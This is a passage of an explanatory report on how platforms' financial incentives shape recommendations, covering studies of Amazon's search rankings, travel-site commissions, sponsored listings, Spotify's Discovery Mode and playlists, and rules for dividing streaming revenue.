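This is the best evidence that a shop's financial interest affects its recommendations, but it does not show how. Amazon might boost its own stock, train the recommender to increase profit, or require that a suggested item be in its warehouse and sold by Amazon itself. Any of these would produce the same pattern. Chen and Tsai also do not observe Amazon's costs, so they infer that it earns more from selling items itself than from commissions.

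### Do Amazon's own brands rank too high?

Public debate has mostly focused on self-preferencing, in which a platform ranks its own products above comparable ones from other companies. Three research teams have compared the search positions of Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, with those of rival brands.

In *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) used a browser extension to record 3,019 searches by 184 American shoppers. In *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, Waldfogel (2024) ran 100 common searches every week on 22 national Amazon sites, collecting more than 8 million usable listings. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used about a million daily observations from Germany, France and Britain to measure how visible each product was across unpaid search results.

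| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Farronato and colleagues | Amazon brands and products with similar prices, ratings and delivery | Amazon brands 4 places higher |
| Waldfogel | Amazon brands and products with similar prices, ratings and Prime status | Amazon brands 24 places higher |
| Jürgensmeier and Skiera | Amazon Basics and other sellers' own-label products | Amazon Basics 46–50% less visible |
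| Jürgensmeier and Skiera | The same product with Amazon or an outside company as default seller | Amazon 4.9% more visible in one sample, no clear difference in seven |

The first two numbers are hard to compare, partly because Waldfogel's searches returned about 150 listings each and the shoppers' searches returned 76. But the results for Amazon Basics point in the opposite direction. That disagreement arises because, as Reimers (2024) points out, nobody knows which positions a platform's own products should get in an unbiased ranking.

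All three teams estimate those positions from the data they have on each product. If shoppers like Amazon's batteries for a reason missing from the data, the batteries will seem to rank too high. Including more data can create the opposite error. When Jürgensmeier and Skiera compared default sellers, they adjusted for each product's sales rank, among other things. Popular products deserve good positions, but a good position also increases sales, so the adjustment could hide some favoritism.

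Another kind of test compares how well products sell when they hold the same rank. Suppose two packs of batteries take turns in third place, and Amazon's sells 40 times per thousand views while a rival's sells 60 times. Amazon's pack would then seem to be ranked higher than shoppers' choices justify. Jürgensmeier and Skiera used a version of this test to check their results. The test requires sales figures, which Waldfogel notes platforms do not generally share.

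Waldfogel avoids part of the problem by looking at change over time. In September 2023 the European Commission named Amazon a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that bars the largest platforms from favoring their own products in rankings. About two months later, the ranking advantage of Amazon's brands fell abruptly from 30 places to 20, while other major brands kept their positions. The appeal of products such as batteries does not change that fast, so Amazon had probably changed its search results. Most of the fall came from a change in which Amazon products appeared, since the same product in the same search fell by only about two places.

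The fall was similar outside Europe, where the Act does not apply. The US Federal Trade Commission had also sued Amazon that September, accusing it among other things of biasing its search results, so the European law may not have been the only cause. It is also unclear whether the original 30 places were unfair, since Amazon may have removed a bias or may have pushed good products down to look compliant. In a March 2024 report to European regulators, the company said its ranking models do not take into account who sells a product.

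### Would shoppers gain from a neutral ranking?

*Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, 2025) describes an experiment with about 1,500 frequent Amazon shoppers. A browser extension hid Amazon's brands from one group, hid random products from another, and left a third group's pages unchanged. People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times, but fewer reviews. They did not search longer or visit other shops more often.

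The researchers then used these choices to estimate how much each shopper valued each product. In their model, removing Amazon's brands reduces consumer surplus, the value people get beyond what they pay, by 5.5%, or 18 cents per search. Moving the brands down four places, enough to cancel their apparent advantage, reduces consumer surplus by 0.33%. About two of those places reflect appeal that the search page did not show. The other two are unexplained, but moving the brands down by only those two does not help shoppers either, because some particularly like Amazon's brands and benefit from finding them quickly.

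So a ranking can favor the platform and still do its users little harm. But the estimate covers only the short run and depends on an assumption about how sensitive shoppers are to prices. It also leaves out the possibility that rival manufacturers will stop developing products if they expect to rank below Amazon's. (Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had finished the research.) Amazon's brands made up only 2.5% of what the participants bought. Chen and Tsai's result concerns a much larger part of the business, the ordinary branded goods that Amazon sells alongside outside companies.

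Regulators have acted before economists have agreed on a test. South Korea's competition authority fined the online shop Coupang 162.8 billion won in 2024. The authority alleged that Coupang had manipulated its search results between 2019 and 2023 to keep at least 64,250 products that it made or sold directly at the top, according to KED Global's *Coupang fined $102 mn for alleged search algorithm manipulation*. Coupang replied that supermarkets also put their own brands in prominent places, Asia Business Daily reported. At an appeal hearing in June 2026, the two sides argued over whether a shop's ranking should reflect its business judgment or the objective quality of the products, according to *Coupang, KFTC clash over ranking algorithms in latest appeal hearing* (Lee, 2026).

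In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for giving its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results better positions and more eye-catching displays than rival services, according to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The announcement does not base the case on a count of ranking places. Google's search engine earns most of its revenue from advertising, so a company can have a reason to favor its own services even if it doesn't run a shop.

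### Hotels that are cheaper elsewhere

A travel site earns its commission only if the guest books through it. Suppose 10% of the people who see a hotel on the site would book a $150 room there, and the commission is 15%. Each showing earns the site an average of $2.25. If the hotel offers a lower price on its own website and half of those guests book there instead, the average falls to about $1.13. A less suitable hotel that charges $150 everywhere and has a 6% chance of a booking earns the site $1.35 per showing, so it ranks higher if the site sorts by expected commission.

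Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2020), in *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, found this pattern in real search results, where hotels ranked higher on travel sites when they charged more on other channels. They interpret this as a way for the sites to discipline hotels that undercut them, at the expense of travelers, who see worse results. This is the other motive in Hagiu and Jullien's model, in which a company diverts customers to influence what stores do. But the invented example involves no intention to discipline anyone. A recommender that only maximized expected commissions would also rank hotels lower if they were cheaper elsewhere, and hotels would learn to avoid charging less on other channels.

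Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, made a similar complaint in 2025 about Amazon's system for checking whether outside sellers' prices are too high. Offers that fail the check lose the Buy Box, the panel with the main purchase button, and become harder to find in search. One of the checks compared sellers' prices with those of other online retailers, according to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third-party seller prices on marketplace*. A seller could pass it by charging less on Amazon, which would help shoppers there, or by persuading other retailers to charge more.

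The authority banned the system in February 2026, except in special cases such as price gouging. Even in those cases, according to the law firm Linklaters, Amazon may not make an offer less visible in the Buy Box because of price alone. Amazon said it would appeal. The ruling protects sellers' freedom to set prices, but a recommender designed purely to serve shoppers would also hide overpriced offers.

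### Paid positions

Many online shops now sell places in their search results to the companies whose products they list, which adds advertising to a business that otherwise earns on each sale. In the Amazon searches that Farronato and colleagues recorded in 2022, sponsored products appeared about seven places higher than unpaid ones in the same search. Amazon's own brands got an advantage 30% to 60% as large, without necessarily paying for it.

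If sellers pay for each click, the shop's expected income from showing item $i$ becomes

$$P_{\text{buy}}\times m_i+P_{\text{click}}\times b_i,$$

where $b_i$ is the price the seller pays per click. Add one more $40 grinder to the earlier example. It has only a 4% chance of selling, at a commission of $6, but 25% of shoppers would click on it and its maker pays $2 per click. The shop expects 24 cents in commission and 50 cents from clicks. The total of 74 cents puts the least suitable grinder in the first position.

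The maker pays an average of $12.50 in click fees for each grinder it sells, and it would stop bidding if too few clicks led to sales. This ties these ads more closely to what shoppers want than ads in the middle of a video, which earn money whether or not anyone buys. But sellers with large profit margins can outbid sellers with better products. The shop can also earn from several clicks before one purchase, so it has some reason to keep people comparing products instead of showing them the right one immediately.

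Brin and Page's worry about search engines also applies to shops, which could sell more top positions by making their unpaid results slightly worse. But a shop that can sell its best positions gives up a fee whenever it puts its own brand there for free, so sponsored listings might reduce self-preferencing. The ranking studies cannot test either possibility because they do not include what sellers paid.

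### Margin in place of minutes

A platform that earns on each sale gets no direct reward for the time customers spend on it. A film rental service earns the same $4 from a 90-minute comedy as from a three-hour epic, and nothing more if the customer watches another trailer. In the earlier three-item example, the celebrity quarrel ranked last when the platform earned a commission.

The rental service earns the same $4 if the customer hates the film and turns it off after ten minutes. A purchase reflects what people expect to like, so a recommender trained on purchases can favor films with misleading trailers, just as one trained on clicks favors misleading thumbnails. Refunds, reviews and lost repeat business correct this only if the company takes them into account.

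A platform that earns on each sale can still benefit when people spend more time on a product. An app store that takes a commission on purchases inside a game earns more when players keep playing and paying, so it has a reason to promote games that are hard to put down. This incentive is inferred from the fees. The European Commission fined Google €430 million in July 2026 over the fees and restrictions it imposes when developers on its app store, Google Play, direct customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, but the decision did not concern how the store ranks apps.

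Earning on each sale also gives a platform a reason to favor items with higher margins, which matters whenever two suitable items earn it different amounts. Differences in cost can create the same incentive, as when a streaming service owes less for one song than for another. The incentive is hard to detect from outside because it often favors the same items as a ranking made for the customer. For example, on 21 of the 22 Amazon sites that Waldfogel studied, cheaper products tended to rank higher than similar expensive ones, which looks like good service. But in Farronato and colleagues' model of demand, a 10% price cut raises a product's sales by about 50%, so a shop that ranked products only to maximize its commissions would also put the cheaper one first.

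## Do streaming services steer listeners toward cheaper music?

Music subscribers pay a fixed fee, so a service earns more by playing whichever of two similar songs it owes less for, provided the listener barely notices. A shop has a similar incentive to promote its own coffee grinder, but shoppers can compare prices, while listeners can't see what a song costs the service.

In this example with invented numbers, a streaming service has to choose the next song after an album ends. The listener has an 80% chance of enjoying song A and a 77% chance of enjoying song B. Each song listeners enjoy makes them slightly more likely to keep subscribing, which is worth an average of 2 cents to the service. The royalty is 0.4 cents for song A and 0.28 cents for song B, whose owner accepts 30% less. Playing A is worth 0.80 × 2 − 0.4 = 1.2 cents, and playing B is worth 0.77 × 2 − 0.28 = 1.26 cents, so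 the service plays B.

The choice between them breaks even when

$$q_A-q_B=\frac{c_A-c_B}{V},$$

where $q$ is the chance that the listener enjoys the song, $c$ is its royalty and $V$ is the value of an enjoyed song. Here the saving of 0.12 cents divided by 2 cents gives 0.06, so B is more profitable as long as its chance of pleasing the listener is above 74%. If an enjoyed song were worth 10 cents, the tolerable loss would shrink to 1.2 percentage points and the service would play A.

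A company can't measure $V$ for a single song, for the same reasons that renewal is a poor training label, but it can test a policy of playing cheaper songs. Suppose the policy replaces 100 songs a month for each subscriber, saving 12 cents per subscriber, and the company loses $40 of future profit whenever a subscriber cancels. The policy breaks even if it makes an extra 0.3% of subscribers cancel each month. If 2% normally cancel each month, a test could detect that change with roughly 35,000 people in each group. A company that tracked only savings, skips and listening time might miss the extra cancellations.

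### When an extra stream costs nothing

The example assumes that the service owes a set amount for each play. The incentive can disappear if the service instead owes rights holders a fixed share of its revenue, which they divide according to streams. A service that owes 60% of its $100 million in monthly revenue pays $60 million whichever songs people play, so replacing A with B only moves money from A's owner to B's.

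Steering saves a service money if rights holders have agreed to different percentages of revenue. Suppose each label's share of total streams is multiplied by 60% of revenue for one label and 55% for another. Moving one percentage point of all streams from the first label to the second saves the service $50,000 a month. Steering can also save money if a contract sets a minimum payment per play, if the service has bought some music outright, or if an owner offers a discount on particular plays.

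Services and labels keep most of these contracts confidential. *Streaming Platform and Strategic Recommendation Bias* (Bourreau and Gaudin, 2018) cites leaked terms from a 2011 agreement between Spotify and Sony and from Apple's 2015 offer to independent labels, which showed that services may pay per play, at varying rates. Some contracts therefore imply an incentive to steer listeners toward cheaper music, but outsiders usually cannot tell whether a given service has signed one.

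### Steering as a bargaining threat

Bourreau and Gaudin study a monopoly service that charges a flat fee and carries music from two providers, A and B. Each subscriber has an ideal mix of the two. The service knows that mix and can recommend a different one, but it then has to lower its fee to keep people subscribing. If B charges $\Delta$ more than A for a month of listening, the service raises A's part of everyone's mix by

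$$\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+2t},$$

up to a limit of 100%, where $t$ measures how much subscribers dislike departures from their ideal.

Suppose every subscriber values their ideal mix at $10 a month, $t$ is $4, and a month of listening costs the service $3 if all the music comes from A and $5 if it all comes from B. The service shifts listening toward A by 20 percentage points, so a subscriber who wants equal amounts of each gets 70% of their music from A. The fee falls from $10 to $9.84, and profit per subscriber rises from $6 to $6.20.

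That calculation takes the royalties as given, but the bias disappears when the providers choose them. If the service could not steer listeners, it would need music from both providers to satisfy its subscribers. In the model, each provider would then charge the maximum royalty of $10, and the service would earn nothing. If the service can steer, each provider cuts its royalty to $4 for fear of losing plays to the other. Their music now costs the same, so the service recommends each subscriber's ideal mix. Subscribers still pay $10, so the service earns $6 from each. An audit would find its recommendations neutral, even though its ability to bias them had cut the royalties it pays by more than half.

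The threat works only if listeners tend to accept what the service plays. In an extension of the model, listeners can make the effort to find their own music. With these numbers, the result holds as long as they would pay at least 54 cents a month to avoid that effort. In another extension, the service owns provider A and gets A's music at no cost. B then charges $8, and the service shifts listening toward A's music by 50 percentage points, so a subscriber who wants equal amounts of A's and B's music hears only A's.

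Royalties can also differ because some music is better. In *Not as Good as It Used to Be* (2024), Gambato and Sandrini model two providers that can invest in quality. The better provider charges higher royalties, so the service steers listeners away from it. If nothing limits the steering, neither provider has any reason to improve.

In 2014 the online radio company Pandora openly agreed with Merlin, a coalition of independent labels, to play their recordings more often in exchange for lower royalties. Pandora described the agreement to the Copyright Royalty Board, which sets some US music royalties, and reported experiments in which it played songs more or less often depending on who owned the recordings. According to Bourreau and Gaudin, these changes had very little effect on how long people listened, and in most cases the effect was not statistically significant. Pandora wanted the board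 to set lower rates, so it gained from showing that it could do without any particular label. Its listeners also could not choose individual songs, whereas a Spotify subscriber who dislikes a recommendation can play something else.

In an older example from video, Netflix's recommender for DVD rentals by mail filtered out films that were out of stock, which steered customers toward discs the company already owned and reduced demand for new releases. Bourreau and Gaudin describe this as a way of cutting costs, but it also spared customers a wait.

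### Does a lump-sum license remove the bias?

If paying per play distorts recommendations, a service and its suppliers could agree on a fixed annual fee for the catalog, so that extra plays cost the service nothing. Netflix licenses films and series from outside studios in a similar way, paying fixed fees for set periods.

Drugov and Jeon (2026) find in *Dynamic Recommendation Bias* that a service still has a reason to steer, because this year's recommendations affect next year's negotiations. In their two-period model, a video service has its own content and licenses more from an outside studio. Subscribers do not know at first which kind suits them, and they learn this partly from what the service recommends.

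When the service recommends its own content, more people come to think they like that kind of content. They would then be more willing to stay if the studio left, so the service can offer the studio less in their next negotiation. But the service also wants people to expect a lot from a subscription that includes both catalogs, and it can raise those expectations by recommending whichever content is better overall. These motives conflict if the studio's content is better. The more bargaining power the service has, the more weight it gives to raising expectations, because it keeps more of what subscribers pay for the combined catalog.

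Suppose the service's own content would suit 30% of subscribers best. If the service has enough bargaining power to capture 60% of the gain from a deal, then in the model it recommends its own content to 54% of all subscribers. If it can capture 90%, it recommends its own content to only about 12% and sends too many people to the studio's content. Subscribers in the model correctly guess how biased the recommendations are, so they pay less for them in the first period. The service would be better off promising not to steer, but nobody could check whether it had kept the promise.

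Drugov and Jeon prove that the incentive exists under these assumptions, but they do not measure what any company does. Netflix promotes its own productions heavily, which fits the bargaining motive. It would also have reason to promote them if its subscribers liked them or if it wanted to recoup what it had spent.

### How Discovery Mode works

The clearest documented link between royalties and recommendations is Discovery Mode, which Spotify announced in 2020. An artist or label names the songs it wants Spotify to promote and accepts a lower royalty on some of their streams. Spotify's *Amplifying Artist Input in Your Personalized Recommendations* called the lower rate a "promotional recording royalty rate".

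Spotify requires an artist to have at least 25,000 monthly listeners and three eligible songs to use Discovery Mode. A song qualifies if it has been on Spotify for at least 30 days and has had at least 20 recent streams in the parts of the service where Discovery Mode operates, among other conditions. The artist's team chooses songs between the 11th and the end of each month for a campaign that starts on the first of the next month.

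During the campaign, Spotify adds the team's choice of songs as a signal to the algorithms behind some personalized listening. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these places as Radio, Autoplay (the songs that play when an album or playlist ends) and several kinds of automatically generated mix. In return, Spotify takes a 30% commission on the recording royalties, but not the songwriter royalties, from every stream of the chosen songs in those places. It takes no commission on streams elsewhere, such as when someone searches for the song.

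The arrangement resembles an ad auction in which every bidder offers the same 30% and pays only when the song plays. It also gives Spotify a reason to steer listeners that does not depend on its main contracts with labels, because a song in Discovery Mode would cost Spotify less than one outside it even if every label received the same share of revenue. Spotify has not published the size of the boost, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is larger or smaller than the saving alone would justify.

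### Who gains from the discount?

The commission applies to every stream in those places, including streams the song would have had anyway. An artist with 10,000 such streams at the invented rate of $0.004 would normally earn $40. If Discovery Mode increased the streams by 20% to 12,000, the artist would earn $33.60, or 16% less. To break even, the artist needs 1/0.7 times as many streams, an increase of about 43%, or enough new listeners who go on to play the songs elsewhere.

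Spotify maintains that many artists benefit from *Discovery Mode*. Its page on the program reports that, on average, artists get 50% more saves, 44% more additions to users' playlists and 37% more follows during the first month, based on statistical modeling. In a letter to two members of Congress, Spotify (2021) wrote that its pilot had increased participants' number of listeners by over 40%. It also described an artist who entered 33 songs, of which 14 did extremely well and the others had neutral or negative results. These figures don't show how many participants earned more overall, since a save or a new listener may bring in hardly any royalties.

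The figures also leave out the artists who did not take part. If people listen to Autoplay for the same amount of time either way, each extra play for one song takes a play from another. If every song joined, none would gain an advantage and all would pay the commission. The members of Congress had called this possibility a "race to the bottom". Spotify replied that competition open to everyone was healthier than a system in which only artists with large marketing budgets could promote themselves. It added that artists with fewer than a million monthly listeners had gained 1.5 times as much in streams as bigger ones. That supports its case that the pilot helped smaller artists, but their advantage could shrink as more artists join.

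Spotify defends its recommendations by saying that joining Discovery Mode does not guarantee a song any plays. The company says that it promotes songs only to people it thinks will like them, and cuts back if listeners skip them. It also told Congress that Discovery Mode would not influence the vast majority of streams. All of these claims can be true of a service that steers listeners toward cheaper music. The service in the opening example also plays a song that the listener will probably enjoy, and drops it once its appeal falls below a threshold.

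*Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) models the program with two labels and listeners who can either choose songs themselves, which takes effort, or let the service play background music. If the service biases the background music too far from listeners' tastes, they choose more songs themselves and will pay less for a subscription. A discount from a label makes a stronger bias worthwhile for the service, even though listeners will pay less.

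A label that offers a discount gains only if the service would not have favored its songs otherwise, in which case the service gains too. But the label with the cheaper music may already have been getting extra plays without a discount. It would rather not offer one, but if it refuses, its rival can offer a discount and reverse the bias. It therefore accepts a lower royalty to keep plays it already had, and only the service gains. In both cases, listeners put more effort into avoiding music they do not want, which Gambato and Sandrini count as a loss of efficiency. They assume in their model that people do not anticipate bias in background music because they are not listening closely.

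### The "payola" lawsuit

In November 2025 Genevieve Capolongo, a Spotify subscriber in New York, sued the company over Discovery Mode and other alleged commercial influences on its recommendations. Her *Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges that Spotify promised listening based on subscribers' own tastes, while hidden payments shaped what they heard. She calls this a modern form of payola, the practice of record companies paying radio stations to play their songs. She said she preferred music outside the mainstream but kept getting major-label artists such as Drake and Justin Bieber.

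No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In a *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026), Judge John Koeltl ruled on April 30 that Spotify's terms of use required the plaintiff to take the dispute to private arbitration. He dismissed the claims she had brought on behalf of other users with prejudice, which means she cannot file them again, and paused the rest of the case. The plaintiff estimated her damages at between $5 and $21. The arbitration service's filing fee is $215, though the judge noted that the arbitrator could make the losing side pay it.

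The ruling reduces the chance that the case will make internal records public. The law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was also recruiting Spotify users for claims about Discovery Mode in June 2026 but has since stopped taking new clients, according to its page *Did Spotify Mislead You About Personalized Music Recommendations?* (2026).

An investigation by the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, may reveal more. In April 2026 he demanded information from Spotify, Apple Music, Pandora, Amazon Music and YouTube Music. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas AG accuses music platforms of accepting bribes to promote artists* reports that Paxton is looking for undisclosed deals that affect playlists or recommendation rankings. Complete Music Update's *Music streaming services targeted as Texas attorney general launches payola investigation* raises the possibility of licensing deals that give some labels extra promotion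 in return for lower royalties. Pandora made such a deal with Merlin, but the investigation is not evidence that the other services have.

### Do Spotify's playlists favor independent labels?

Economists have found some evidence of favoritism in Spotify's playlists, most of it from before Discovery Mode existed. Independent labels' music is widely thought to cost streaming services less than music from the three major labels, Universal, Sony and Warner, so a service trying to save money should promote more independent music. But the majors together owned about 18% of Spotify in 2008 and 6% by 2018, which gave people in the industry a reason to expect Spotify to favor the majors' music instead.

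*Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) looked for bias in New Music Friday, a weekly list of new songs that Spotify employees choose and rank in each country. It analyzed 14,747 top-20 placements from 26 countries in 2017, using the same kind of test that Jürgensmeier and Skiera applied to Amazon's search results. If major-label songs went on to get more streams than independent songs with the same rank, the employees had probably ranked the independent songs too high.

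Independent songs ranked about two places higher than their later streams justified. Spotify's employees acted as if a stream of an independent song were worth 40% more than a stream of a major-label song. The major labels may have advertised their songs more outside Spotify, but the researchers found no sign that this explained the result.

A lower royalty could explain that extra weight, but the same study found that songs by women ranked 1.4 places higher than their later streams justified, and Spotify has no obvious financial reason to favor women. Its employees may have wanted to give a chance to artists who struggle elsewhere in the industry, which could also explain some of the preference for independent labels.

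In a larger study, *Platform Power Struggle*, Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen (2024) followed 519,810 new songs from 2017 to 2020. They measured promotion by counting places on playlists of new music, giving more weight to playlists with more followers. Independent labels' share of this promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020. Over the same period, Spotify reported paying a falling share of its royalties to its major-label suppliers.

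The study also estimated how many streams a song gains from being on a playlist. Popular songs get onto popular playlists, so simply comparing songs on and off a playlist would exaggerate the effect. Aguiar and Waldfogel had earlier found that only about half of the link between a song's rank on New Music Friday and its later success was causal. The rest reflected the employees' skill at spotting hits. The new study built on a method that measures sudden changes in streams when a song joins or leaves a playlist. Across the 3,267 most-followed lists of new music, each additional thousand followers brought a song 6.6 more streams a day. A place on a list with a million followers would therefore add about 6,600 streams a day.

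Some of the growth in independent music may have come from Spotify trying out more little-known songs. The number of places on these playlists roughly doubled, from 115,000 to 237,000, which made room for more of these songs, and some became hits. Spotify would have reason to look for such songs even if it cared only about pleasing listeners, and lower royalties would then be a welcome side effect.

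Aguiar and colleagues also repeated the test for bias on this larger set of playlists. Relative to how well the songs later performed, Spotify's lists promoted independent songs more than the major labels' lists did. But so did lists run by people and companies with no connection to the major labels. These curators do not pay Spotify's royalties, so they save nothing by choosing cheaper songs. The major labels may have favored their own artists, which would make everyone else look biased toward independents.

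The playlist studies show that Spotify can shift large numbers of streams and that it increasingly used this power in favor of independent labels, but its motive is an inference. The studies also cover playlists that are the same for every listener, so they do not show whether cost affects the personalized recommendations that most resemble a feed.

### Music made for the background

Listeners would be least likely to notice cheaper music while working or falling asleep. The journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* in January 2025 that Spotify had an internal program called Perfect Fit Content. Production companies supplied tracks for moods such as concentration and relaxation, often under invented artist names and on terms that gave Spotify a better profit margin. Drawing on internal messages and interviews with former employees, Pelly reported that by 2023 more than 150 playlists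 consisted almost entirely of this music.

Spotify denied to Pelly that it had encouraged staff to add the tracks to playlists, or that playlist editors were unhappy with the program. When similar stories appeared in 2017, the company said that it had never created fake artists, that it did not own the music, and that it paid royalties on everything in its playlists. All three statements could be true even if Spotify paid lower royalties on commissioned tracks than on others.

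Gambato and Sandrini cite Pelly's report and note that the practice would make obvious economic sense, since inattentive listeners are unlikely to object to a cheaper substitute. Replacing one quiet piano piece with another, as in the opening example, may barely reduce listeners' enjoyment, so even a small discount would make the swap profitable. But commissioned music could also suit the playlist's purpose better, since a memorable song can distract someone who is studying. Comparing skip rates and listening times for commissioned and ordinary tracks in the same playlist positions would help separate these explanations, and Spotify has that data.

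In October 2026, Spotify said it had kept more than 50 million tracks that it classed as spam or "slop" out of its recommendations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Such tracks are cheap to make but can still earn an ordinary royalty, so Spotify has little reason to promote them unless their owners also accept less for each play. Their exclusion is therefore weak evidence against the claim that Spotify steers listeners toward music with lower royalties.

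### Audiobooks and songwriters' royalties

A service can also cut royalties without changing what anyone hears. In March 2024 Spotify began treating its main US subscription as a bundle of music and audiobooks. US rules let a service pay songwriters and music publishers less when it sells music with another product, because part of the fee then counts as payment for that product. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, which collects these royalties, sued Spotify that May.

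Judge Analisa Torres ruled in January 2025 that Spotify's subscription qualifies as a bundle because its 15 hours of audiobooks a month have more than token value. The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC) now argues that Spotify overvalues the audiobooks when it calculates what it owes for music. On September 1, 2026, the judge refused to let the MLC appeal the first ruling early but threw out one of Spotify's defenses, according to Hypebot's *Spotify and The MLC Both Score Wins in Latest Royalty Ruling* (2026). The music columnist Robert Levine estimates that bundling has let Spotify keep about $592 million over roughly two and a half years, Boles (2026) reports in *Spotify kept $592m via audiobook bundling, column says*.

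The dispute over the bundle is good evidence that Spotify looks for ways to reduce its royalties. But the bundle gives Spotify no reason to recommend one song over another, though some people cite the dispute as a reason to suspect its recommendations. The bundle lowers what Spotify owes songwriters across the whole subscription, without making any song cheaper than another.

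## How does the rule for dividing streaming revenue change what gets played?

A streaming service that owes rights holders a fixed share of its revenue needs a rule for splitting that money among them. The rule determines how much an extra play is worth to artists, labels and fraudsters, all of whom try to influence what people hear. It gives the service itself no direct reason to recommend one song over another, because it does not change the total the service pays.

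### Two ways to split $14

Most services use pro-rata division, which puts all the subscription money into one pool and shares it according to each artist's part of total streams. Under user-centric division, each subscriber's money goes only to the artists that subscriber played. Suppose there are $m$ subscribers and $b$ dollars of each one's fee go to artists. Subscriber $j$ plays artist $i$ a total of $t_{ij}$ times, and plays $T_j$ songs altogether. If $T$ is the number of streams on the whole service, artist $i$ earns

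$$R_i^{\text{pro-rata}}=m\,b\,\frac{\sum_j t_{ij}}{T},\qquad R_i^{\text{user-centric}}=\sum_j b\,\frac{t_{ij}}{T_j}.$$

Services usually count a stream once someone has played a song for 30 seconds. The money goes to the rights holder, often a label, which then pays the artist whatever their contract requires.

Suppose a streaming service has two subscribers who pay $10 each, and it gives 70% of its revenue to artists. In one month, one subscriber plays artist X 90 times and the other plays artist Y 10 times. Then a fraudster opens a third $10 account and programs a bot to stream the fraudster's own track 1,000 times.

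| | Artist X | Artist Y | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-rata, two subscribers | $12.60 | $1.40 | – |
| User-centric, two subscribers | $7.00 | $7.00 | – |
| Pro-rata, with the bot | $1.72 | $0.19 | $19.09 |
| User-centric, with the bot | $7.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 |

After paying the fee, the fraudster makes about $9 under pro-rata division and loses $3 under user-centric division. X and Y lose most of their income under pro-rata division even though their fans listen as before.

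### Volume or a larger part of someone's listening

Before the bot arrives, every stream earns 14 cents under pro-rata division. Under user-centric division, a play of X earns about 8 cents and a play of Y earns 70. X already gets its one listener's whole $7 under this rule, so its label would gain nothing by persuading that listener to play X 180 times instead of 90. Under pro-rata division, the extra plays would raise X's income from $12.60 to $13.26.

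Pro-rata division rewards artists for total plays, including plays that run all night while someone sleeps. Under user-centric division, artists earn more when they make up a larger share of each person's listening, which helps artists whose fans play little else.

The rule also affects how much a recommendation is worth. Suppose a light listener chooses 20 songs a month, while a heavy listener chooses 20 and lets playlists and autoplay pick another 480. Those 480 plays earn $12.92 of the $14 under pro-rata division but only $6.72 under user-centric division. A label would have less reason to pay for recommended plays after a switch to user-centric division, which could weaken demand for programs such as Discovery Mode. This depends on heavy listeners letting the service pick a larger share of their songs than light listeners do. If the share were the same for both, recommended plays would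 earn the same under either rule.

Real listening records show a similar pattern. *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms* (Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero, 2023) describes an analysis by Haampland and colleagues of 427 million streams from more than 140,000 users of a leading French service. Compared with pro-rata division, user-centric division favored "organic" streams, which users chose themselves, over curated ones such as those from playlists. It also reduced the advantage of superstars. Because the analysis recalculated payments for past listening, it cannot show whether labels would compete less for playlist places after a switch to user-centric division, or whether people would hear different songs.

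### Which artists can afford to stay?

A division rule can change what people play more directly if it pays some artists so little that they leave the service. In *Revenue-Sharing Allocation Strategies for Two-Sided Media Platforms*, Alaei, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) work out which sets of artists each rule can keep on a service. They find that both the service and the artists can prefer pro-rata division, even though light listeners then subsidize heavy ones.

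The two-subscriber example shows how this can happen. Suppose artist X will leave if paid less than $10 a month, while artist Y will stay for $1. Pro-rata division keeps both, but user-centric division pays X only $7. X then leaves, the heavy listener has nothing left to play and cancels, and the service loses half its revenue. If each artist needed $6 instead, only user-centric division would keep them both.

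According to Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero's summary, Alaei and colleagues recommend pro-rata division when the most popular artists are also the ones heavy listeners play. A service that depends on a star whose fans are heavy listeners might not be profitable under user-centric division. The argument is weaker for an artist who earns mostly from concerts and would stay on Spotify for a very small payment.

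### Should streams count equally, or subscribers?

Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero compare the rules using axioms, properties that a reasonable rule should arguably have. One axiom, homogeneity, is that if every subscriber plays one artist twice as often as another, the first artist should count for twice as much. Both rules satisfy homogeneity and an axiom about combining separate groups of subscribers.

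The rules differ in how much influence they give each subscriber. Among rules that satisfy those two axioms, only pro-rata division gives two people who play an artist equally often the same effect on that artist's importance, and only user-centric division gives every subscriber the same total effect. The choice between them therefore depends on whether someone who plays nine times as much music should direct nine times as much money.

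Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero prefer user-centric division, partly because it satisfies an axiom that guarantees each artist at least the money from subscribers who play only that artist. Y's one listener contributes $7 to artists, but Y gets only $1.40 under pro-rata division. If Y and that listener left and started their own service on the same terms, Y would earn five times as much.

*Anonymized Risk Sharing* (Jiao, Kou and colleagues, 2026) offers another theoretical justification for the user-centric rule. It starts from axioms for pooling money among people whose identities and preferences are unknown. One axiom requires that each member's expected payout equal their contribution.

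*Monotonicity in streaming problems* (2026) is more favorable to pro-rata division, because it finds that payments respond better under that rule when streams rise or fall. For example, an artist might reasonably expect not to lose money when their total streams rise and everyone else's stay the same. Suppose the light listener switches to X and plays it 10 times, while the heavy listener plays X 80 times and Y 12 times. X's total is still 90 and Y's has risen from 10 to 12, but under user-centric division Y's income falls from $7 to 91 cents. Under pro-rata division it rises from $1.40 to $1.65.

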